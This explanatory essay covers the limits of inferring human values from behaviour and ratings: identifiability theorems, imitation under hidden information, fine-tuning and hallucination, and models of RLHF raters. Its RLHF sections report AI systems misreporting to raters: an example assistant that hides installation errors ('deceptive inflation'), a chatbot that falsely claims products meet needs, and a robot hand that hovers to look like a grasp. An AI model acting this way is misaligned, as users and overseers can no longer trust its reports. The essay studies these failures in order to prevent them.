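Whatever the system does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose that, under one reward, the best policy scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A system that scores 70 has a regret of 30. Under the opposite reward, the same system scores −70 and the best possible score is 0, so its regret is 70. The two regrets add up to 100 whatever the system scores, so one of them must be at least 50. This bound describes the worst case, and it applies only if the system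 can't rule out the opposite reward.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Nobody believes that a judge wants nothing or hates every decision they make. Scientists often exclude far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle can rule out these explanations of the judge. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

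Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour already contain the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But the three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The first consists of a program that outputs the policy whatever reward it is given, and a reward of zero. The other two need only a few more lines. All three are therefore close to the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour.

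Goals may make behaviour easier to describe, but this does not rule out the first pair. The shortest program for a judge's decisions may well calculate each defendant's risk and compare it with a threshold. The planner in the first pair can contain that whole calculation while the reward stays at zero.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that treats any reward as the original planner would treat its opposite:

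(−planner)(reward) = planner(−reward)

If we also reverse the reward, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. A judge who wants to prevent crime and is fairly good at it becomes a judge who wants to cause crime and is correspondingly bad at it. The program for the second judge needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Behaviour alone does not show which parts of it are biased, and people's judgements about that vary. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling problem and sometimes changed their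 minds. The main conclusion does not depend on this conjecture, because simplicity could not pick out the sensible pair even if all the pairs were equally simple.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd pairs near the top of the ranking. Penalising only complex rewards favours the pair with a reward of zero, and penalising only complex planners favours the other two. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a programmer could build new absurd pairs that divide the complexity between planner and reward. Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible.

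### What remains unknown about a rational person

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning were already familiar with a milder ambiguity, which remains even if the planner is known. In many of the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people follow the noisily rational formula and have accurate beliefs about where each action leads. An observer still can't tell a reward r from any reward of the form

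r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is the weight on later rewards. The function h can assign any number to each situation. This way of changing a reward, known as reward shaping, works like a bonus for entering a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it, so it doesn't change which actions are best.

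Suppose a driver can go home over a bridge and through a village, or take a tunnel. The driver dislikes each minute of travel equally and doesn't discount later minutes (γ = 1). The shaped reward below adds a bonus of 8 for reaching the village.

| Part of the journey | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge to the village | −10 | −2 |
| Village to home | −10 | −18 |
| Tunnel to home | −25 | −25 |
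| Harbour to home | −20 | −20 |

Both rewards give the bridge route a total of −20 and the tunnel −25. A navigation app using either one would correctly recommend the bridge, whereas an app using the opposite of the true reward would recommend the tunnel. Shaping is therefore harmless as long as the roads stay the same.

The shaped reward causes trouble when the roads change. If roadworks diverted everyone crossing the bridge to the harbour, the true reward for that route would be −30, and the driver should take the tunnel. The shaped reward would still include the bonus for crossing the bridge, but the driver would never reach the village, so the penalty for leaving it would not apply. The total would be −22, so the app would recommend the bridge.

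An observer who knows the reward for one action in every situation can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly, but it may fail to predict what people do when circumstances change. Observing the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment can also help, but only if the planner is known. It cannot exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, which fit behaviour in every environment.

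There are many more unknowns if people's beliefs may be wrong. If a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, ten probabilities fully describe their behaviour, one for each situation. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the model behind those choices: ten for the rewards, one for how much the person discounts the future, and 200 for beliefs about what each action leads to.

The usual assumption is that people's beliefs are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. Some newer methods learn directly from records of what followed each action, without estimating anyone's beliefs, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume accurate beliefs. Researchers can instead assume they know the rewards and infer the beliefs, as some have done with tennis players. Rawat and Rust doubt that people are perfect optimisers, since a computer can beat every human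 at chess. They report that researchers have done relatively little work on whether people's poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

Choices alone don't show whether the randomness in them reflects private information. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, under standard assumptions, someone who responds to influences the observer can't see produces exactly the same data as someone who values varying their choices.

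### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People infer each other's motives all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's values.

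In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites.

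Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards shows what she wants only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she sees, which is an assumption about her planner. Using a judge's response to accurate figures as evidence of what the judge had believed, as in the tests that separated Judges A, B and C, requires the same assumption.

One could also examine the process behind the decision. If Alice were a computer program that called whenever a variable named "chance of winning" was above 50%, she would seem to want money, whereas if she called when it was below 50%, she would seem to want Bob to win. But someone would first have to establish that the variable really represented her chance of winning, which would be much harder in a human brain.

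One normative assumption, that bail judges would rather prevent crimes than cause them, rules out the judge with the reversed planner and reward. It is harder to tell Judge A, who has a lower threshold for the south side, from Judge B, who overestimates its risks, because both want to prevent crime and act sensibly on their beliefs. A developer is unlikely to conclude that a judge wants to cause crime but could easily mistake Judge B for Judge A.

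Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained neural networks to reproduce how simulated people with various biases plan. One version of their method used tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did. Another started with a nearly optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and reward together to fit the behaviour.

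The results were mixed. Learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The theorem still applies, because each version of the approach adds an assumption. In the first, someone supplies the rewards for the training tasks. In the second, the network starts close to optimal planning, which steers it away from explanations in which people pursue the opposite of what they want. That starting point is reasonable, but the behaviour itself doesn't justify it.

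*Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, 2021) examines how much it matters to model the planner correctly. In simulations, treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour. But given the correct model of the bias, an irrational person's behaviour could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person's would.

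The walker who avoids the Donut Store shows how this can happen. The detour lets an observer put both a lower and an upper limit on how much the walker values the cafe, whereas a walker who is never tempted reveals only that they prefer the cafe to a donut. But the observer can calculate those limits only if they know how impatient the walker is and that the walker foresees the temptation. Chan and colleagues' result gives more reason to learn people's biases accurately, but it doesn't provide a way to learn them from behaviour alone.

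### The same freedom in bail records

Rambachan's result about New York's bail judges and Armstrong and Mindermann's result both show that many different values can explain the same choices until someone adds an outside assumption, though they differ in what they leave unrestricted. In Rambachan's result, almost any record of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs if the judge's values may depend on every recorded characteristic.

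| Result | What the analyst assumes | What remains free | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-dependent utility | The person maximises expected utility | How each product divides into probability and utility | Utility that is the same in every state, hypothetical choices, or influence over events |
| Reward shaping | A known planner and accurate beliefs | Bonuses and charges that cancel out | A known reward for one action in each situation, or a second environment |
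| Rambachan's bail result | Accurate beliefs and sensible choices | The judge's values, and what detained defendants would have done | An exclusion restriction and limits on the missing outcomes |
| Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem | Nothing about the planner or the reward | Both | Normative assumptions |

Rambachan's exclusion restriction resembles Savage's convention. Savage's theory treats money as equally valuable whether Mrs Smith lives or dies, and the exclusion restriction treats a needless detention as equally bad whether or not the defendant has missed court before. Both hold a value constant so that the analyst can attribute the remaining differences in behaviour to beliefs. But the bail records can conflict with the combined assumptions of constant values and accurate beliefs, as they did for some of the judges Rambachan tested.

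That conflict shows a mistake only if we also know which outcomes the judge wants to avoid. Rambachan could call a misranking an error because correcting it would reduce both missed court dates and needless detentions. If we assumed nothing about the planner or the reward, the same record would also fit a judge who wanted more of both.

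## When the person and the model see different things

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do and still can't tell what the person wants. Real training data adds a more ordinary problem, because the person and the model often have different facts. A bail judge may hear a threat that never reaches the file, so a model that imitates the judge has less information than the judge did. A chatbot often has more information than its rater, who may score an answer without seeing the web pages the chatbot drew on.

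### A prescription without the test

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to every patient with a positive blood test and to nobody else. The test is always right and half the results are positive, but the charts don't include the results. A model trained on the charts learns that half of patients get the drug and that nothing in the chart predicts which half. A perfect imitator therefore prescribes at random. Out of 100 patients, it treats 25 of the 50 who have the disease and 25 of the 50 who don't, so it is right half the time, and training on more charts would not improve that.

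The imitator loses the doctor's values along with the doctor's information. If the doctor considers a missed case three times as bad as a needless prescription, the doctor's threshold for treating is a 25% risk. Without the test, this doctor would put everyone's risk at 50% and treat them all, which would result in 50 needless prescriptions. The imitator writes 25 needless prescriptions and misses 25 cases, which the doctor would consider as bad as 100 needless prescriptions.

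The imitator's mistakes get worse at the next appointment. Suppose the drug cures 80% of patients who have the disease, and patients without the disease stay unwell for some other reason. When a patient on the drug has not improved, the doctor doubles the dose, knowing that the test was positive. Of the imitator's 30 patients who are on the drug and have not improved, only 5 have the disease. But in the charts, everyone on the drug had the disease, so the imitator treats its own random choice of the drug as evidence of a positive test and doubles the dose for all 30.

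*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action and o what happens afterwards. When the expert chose the action, the right inference is

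P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term, P(a | θ), is the chance that the expert would take this action if θ were true. It is informative because the expert knew θ. The model chose without knowing θ, so for its own actions the term drops out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

In the clinic, the imitator's own prescription now leaves the chance of disease at 50%. The lack of improvement then lowers it to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or one in six, which matches the 5 patients out of 30.

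Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler choosing repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then tries the third machine and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence of which machine is best, its estimate for the third machine rises to 33%, even though it lost. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the estimate falls to 8%. In three simulated runs where the imitator counted its choices as evidence, two settled on a wrong machine. In three runs where it treated them as interventions, all found the best one.

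The remedy lets the model learn from what happens after its first prescription, but that prescription is still a guess because the test result is still missing. The remedy also requires knowing that the test came before the prescription and influenced it, which the charts don't show. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts first and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done. Old charts can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from what the doctor did, the chart no longer shows what would have followed. A different chart that starts with the model's action may belong to a patient with a different test result. In 2021 they considered learning from demonstrations alone an open problem. Adding the test result to the chart would solve it in this clinic, because the model would no longer have to infer the result from the prescription.

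### Stating facts the model never learned

Language models learn from text by people who knew things that the text doesn't mention. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, but it soon repeats the claim. The assistant treats its own claim as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can create a similar gap. The people who write the example answers may know or look up facts that the model lacks. A writer asked where Benedict is might correctly answer "Hubbard County". A model with no information about Benedict could learn from this to name a county whenever it is asked about an unfamiliar place. John Schulman and others suggested that this is one source of hallucinations, the false statements that language models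 present as fact.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

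accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of training examples that were known facts and that the model now answered correctly, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stage of training to 38.8% at the end. When every example was unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

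The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on its existing knowledge. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered only 56% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% to the end of training.

Newer experiments favour another explanation for much of this harm. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in small open-weight models, whose accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points. The researchers then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model knew nothing about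 either kind and learned both perfectly, so both should do equal harm if it were merely learning to answer without knowledge.

| Invented places | Loss of accuracy on known facts after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|
| Realistic names | 10.3 points |
| Names with one piece replaced by random characters | 7.2 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 3.8 points |
| Random codes | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the names were realistic and at most 4 when they were random codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with what the model has stored about similar things, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can disturb what it has learned about Milan. They reduced a 15-point drop to about 2 points by penalising the model for predictions that differed from those of an earlier copy of itself, and it still learned nearly as many new facts.

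This is good evidence against imitation as the main reason models lose facts they once had. It has less bearing on questions a model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Imitation remains a plausible explanation there. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Katie Kang and others in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in much the same way as the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered, so confident examples led to confident answers. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance therefore has to check which questions it can already answer before choosing the examples, because an answer the writer knew to be true may be a guess for the model.

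### Rewarding what looks good

When the rater has less information than the model, the ratings reward whatever the rater thinks happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a rater who compares two sequences of events but sees only an observation of each, such as a log file. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to sequence s after seeing observation o, and G(s) is how good that sequence really is for the rater. The observation then looks worth

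V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The sum runs over every sequence that might have happened. The rater chooses between two observations according to the noisily rational formula applied to V. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats V as if it were G and trains the model to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

Their two main examples involve an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and no attempt is worth 0. Installation works half the time.

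In the first case, the assistant can suppress error messages, and a failure that the user discovers only later is worth −6. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means the assistant hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried, so an empty log looks worth −0.6. In the second case, a successful installation leaves the log empty unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which loses the user 1 point in tedious reading when the installation works. The user thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log means success and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, so an empty log looks worth 2.

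| Case | What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden | Installs normally | 4 | 4 |
| Errors can be hidden | Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |
| Errors can be hidden | Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |
| Success leaves no trace | Installs normally | 4 | 0 |
| Success leaves no trace | Installs with detailed logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
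| Success leaves no trace | Doesn't try | 0 | 2 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors in the first case and to write long logs in the second, although a normal installation is better in both.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. On average, the model makes the rater overestimate its results by more than a reference policy does, here the normal installation, and so it looks better. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. They call the second result overjustification. The model makes the rater underestimate its results by less, but it does worse overall. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

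The rater's level of trust determines which behaviour RLHF rewards. In the first case, RLHF would favour the normal installation if the user suspected a hidden error more than a third of the time. In the second, it would reward the assistant for doing nothing if the user thought there was more than a 35% chance that an empty log meant success.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the policy it picked. That policy must therefore have either more overestimation than the best one, which is deceptive inflation, or less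 underestimation, which is overjustification.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

An analyst who knew a doctor's beliefs could recover the doctor's threshold from yes-or-no decisions in enough uncertain cases, but knowing a rater's beliefs isn't always enough to determine the rater's values. Lang and colleagues show that two sets of values produce identical ratings if, given what the rater believes, every observation has the same average value under both. The ratings therefore determine the values, apart from a constant, only if no other set of values meets this condition. The learner can rule out some candidates by assuming that the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through.

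In the first case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Suppose the user thinks the two equally likely and values such a log at 10. The two kinds of success could be worth 10 each, or 30 with error messages off and −10 with them on. A system that inferred the second pair would turn off error messages every time, even if it knew the user's beliefs exactly. In Lang and colleagues' version of the second case, knowing the beliefs is enough to determine the values, because only one kind of change to the values would leave the ratings the same, and no sum of rewards for individual states could produce it.

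They tested this with simulated raters in four variants of the two cases. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while a system given the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the values ambiguous. They also prove that without such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

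Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing a rater's beliefs in terms of features, because a real rater doesn't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, and the raters approved. A system with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs would attribute the good rating to grasping the ball, not to hovering in front of it.

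In their model, a rating is the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. For example, a child named Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

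Subtracting twice the second rating from the fourth shows that a non-linear plot is worth 2 to Alice. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any other story with these features.

The method can work even when the rater is wrong. Suppose a code reviewer gives 5 to a working program without noticing its security flaw, and −3 to another working program whose flaw they do notice. If the system knows what the reviewer noticed, it can infer that working code is worth 5 and a flaw −8, and correct the first program's score to −3. But if the reviewer never notices a flaw, any value for a flaw, even a positive one, would fit the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the rater's values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed were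 present.

Nobody has a list of the features that a given rater cares about. Lang and Forré show that a system can use a different and larger set of features, as long as it can reproduce every pattern of values and ratings that the rater's own features could. A larger set may leave more ambiguity about the rater's values, but if the ratings still resolve all of it, the inferred values are correct. They propose, but haven't tested, taking the features from the internal representations of large AI models, because researchers have had some success translating those representations into concepts that people understand. One difficulty is that a capable model may represent the code's security flaw correctly, while the method needs a representation of the code as the reviewer misread it.

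### Rating advice after the purchase

Another approach is to give the rater more information before asking for the rating. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before buying has to forecast how the purchase will turn out, and the advice can make that forecast too optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the purchase and its result before the shopper rates the advice. The simulated result depends on what the shopper buys and not on how the chatbot described it, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

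The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version it judged the conversations straight away, and in the other it was first told something about how the purchase had turned out.

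Liang and colleagues scored each shopping trip by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. As training on immediate judgements went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly replied that none of them did.

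The researchers then recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
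| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The large differences in the other three rows come from real people, although a language model supplied the judgements used in training. The setting favoured the method because a table of features determined whether a purchase was suitable. For medical or financial advice, the simulator would have to predict results that may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in those predictions would at least not reward the chatbot for misleading people. But if the simulator missed a drug's side effects, the rater would still approve of the drug.

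### When the learner has to guess the situation

In RLHF, the system that learns from the ratings can also lack information, such as what a user meant by a request. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates the hidden situation from what it observes and then fits a reward function to people's comparisons. The estimates come from an imperfect learned model of how situations change and what they look like.

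They divide the possible error in the learned rewards into three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from the learner's mistaken estimates of the situation, which more comparisons don't correct. The third comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons contain little information about some of the rewards.

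Mistaken estimates can build up, because each one starts from the last. If imperfections in the model add an error of at most c at each step, Zolnouri and Cayci show that the average error in the estimate stays below

c / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ₁) × (4 − 3κ₂)

provided that α is less than 1. Here κ₁ measures how far the next situation is independent of the current one, and κ₂ measures how similar different situations look to the learner. Both run from 0 to 1. If c is 0.01, the limit is 0.02 when α is 0.5 and 0.1 when α is 0.9.

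A hidden fact that never changes, like the result of the doctor's blood test, has a κ₁ of 0. Then α is at least 1 for any κ₂, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A learner might still estimate such a fact well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theory also assumes that people's comparisons reflect what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same observations, so it doesn't cover the user who misinterprets an empty log.

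## Raters who judge by what they expect to happen next

One video shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car swerving away from a wall and scraping it. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving, although only that car is damaged on screen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue that people comparing short clips of behaviour also judge how each clip will continue.

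The user who saw only an empty log had to guess what the software assistant had done. Here the rater sees everything in the clip but has to guess what happens next, so a false belief about the world can still affect the rating.

### Three ways to score a clip

RLHF usually assumes that raters score each clip and choose between clips by applying the noisily rational formula to the scores. Researchers use three models of the score. In the table, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the total future reward the rater expects from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total the rater expects after taking action a there.

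| Model | Score of a clip with T steps | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | The rewards in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | The rewards in the clip plus those expected afterwards |

Partial return is the standard choice. Knox and colleagues proposed cumulative advantage, with Q and V calculated for the best possible behaviour from then on. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues for the bootstrapped return.

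Their main example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid is a row of eight cells with the treasure in cell 8. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. It starts in cell 2. In clip A it moves one step left to cell 1, and in clip B it moves two steps right to cell 4. The row has a wall at each end, but a mistaken rater thinks that a step left from cell 1 leads to cell 8, where the treasure is.

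| Model | Accurate rater's scores for A and B | Mistaken rater's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 and −2 | −1 and −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 and 0 | 0 and −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 and 4 | 8 and 4 |

The mistaken rater values cell 1 at 9 (the treasure minus one step), so clip A's bootstrapped return for that rater is −1 + 9 = 8. The accurate rater knows that the treasure is seven steps from cell 1 and values the cell at only 3.

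Partial return predicts that both raters will choose A because it is shorter, which seems wrong for someone who knows where the treasure is. The other two models predict that the accurate rater will choose B and the mistaken one A. When clips start at the same point, these two models' scores differ only by the value of that point, so they always predict the same choices.

Some evidence suggests that people consider what would happen after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid, and cumulative advantage predicted their choices better than partial return. But the researchers first taught participants the rules and rewards and excluded those who understood them poorly, so the experiment provides little evidence about raters with false beliefs.

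### One choice, three conclusions

Suppose the mistaken rater chooses clip A. A learner that assumes partial return infers that A's single step contains more reward than B's two steps, so it rewards the robot for moving left. It would also misinterpret the accurate rater's choices by treating steps towards the treasure as rewarding in themselves.

A learner that assumes cumulative advantage has a model of the row that includes the wall at its end, and it assumes that the rater is aware of the wall too. Given enough comparisons, it infers that the rater considers moving left the best action in cell 1. That action actually leaves the robot pressed against the wall, so the learner needs a reward function that makes pushing against the wall worthwhile. One such function sets each action's reward equal to the advantage the rater assigns to it.

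| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push against the wall in cell 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move left from cell 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Move right from cell 1, 2 or 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Step onto the treasure from cell 7 | 9 | 0 |

Under the inferred rewards, walking from cell 2 to the treasure scores −4, while going to the left wall and pushing against it forever scores 0, so the robot would push against the wall. The learner has misinterpreted a false belief about the wall as a reward for pushing against it.

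If a learner assumes the bootstrapped return, it fits r and V as separate functions. To find r, it can compare two clips that end in the same cell, since V(s_T) is the same for both and cancels out. If one clip goes straight from cell 2 to cell 1 and another takes three steps to get there, the scores differ by two whatever the rater thinks lies beyond the left edge, so the learner infers that each step has a reward of −1. It can then find V from clips A and B. Their scores differ by four, so the rater must value cell 1 at three more than cell 4, although cell 1 is really worth three less.

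The rater's mistake is now entirely in V. The robot discards V, plans with r and its own map, and walks right to the treasure. Unlike the method that estimated what Lunar Lander players believed about gravity, this one does not identify the rater's beliefs. A rater who expected a second treasure near cell 1 might produce the same V.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general if two axioms hold. The first is that some reward function represents what the rater wants from complete, never-ending futures. The second is that the rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue and choosing the one with the better future. The rater's beliefs about the world and the robot's behaviour can be wrong, but they must be the same for every clip. They must also imply that a clip's effects wear off, so that how often each situation occurs in the long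 run doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

The theorem has two parts. First, for some pair of functions r and V, the rater always prefers the clip with the higher bootstrapped return. Second, in any pair that reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips, r ranks complete futures in the same order as the rater does.

For the first part, let r̄ be the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. It is the same after every clip because the effects of clips wear off. Subtracting it from each step's reward keeps the total for an endless future finite, and that total is

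Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̄] + V(s_T)

This is a bootstrapped return with the reward r − r̄. Subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step does not change which endless future is better.

The second part shows that any two reward functions that fit the rater's preferences can differ only in scale and by a constant. Suppose two functions are shifted and rescaled so that the best action is worth 1 and the worst 0, but another action is worth 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. The rater could then compare a 100-step clip that repeats this action with one that mixes the best and worst actions equally, both ending in the same situation so that V cancels. The first function gives the clips totals of 60 and 50, while the second gives 40 and 50. The functions predict opposite choices, so they can't both fit the rater's preferences.

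The constant is harmless here only because the theory assumes that every future lasts forever. Knox and colleagues point out that the constant matters in tasks that end when the robot succeeds. A robot that loses 1 point per step will hurry to the exit, but adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 point per step and avoid the exit. The proof also uses clips of any length that can jump between any two situations, even if no real robot could make that jump. With the noisily rational formula, short clips can be enough, because how consistently the rater chooses one clip shows how strongly they prefer it.

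Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated raters who both wanted the robot to reach the top-right corner. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it valued every corner highly. The learner estimated a reward and a value for each cell, 50 numbers in all. After about 15,000 comparisons, it recovered the same rewards from both raters, with an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on the ratings, and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same cell. The simulated raters chose exactly as the model assumes, so these results support the fitting method but are not evidence that people choose this way.

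### Where the axioms fail

A clip can change what the rater believes about the world. If the mistaken rater sees the robot push against the left wall without moving, they will probably realise that the wall is solid. Cell 1 was worth 9 to them before that clip and is worth 3 after it, so no single V fits both ratings. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who are uncertain and learn from what they see. A rater may also expect a robot that has moved skilfully to keep doing so, in which case the value of the final situation depends on how the robot got there.

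Permanent damage violates the requirement that effects wear off. Suppose a working robot earns 1 point per step forever and a broken one earns nothing. A rater who thinks far enough ahead prefers any clip in which the robot survives. But if V is 1,000 for a working robot and 0 for a broken one, a clip in which the robot earns 2,000 points and then breaks scores 2,000, while a one-step clip in which it survives scores 1,001. If V is higher for the working robot, a longer clip produces the same error.

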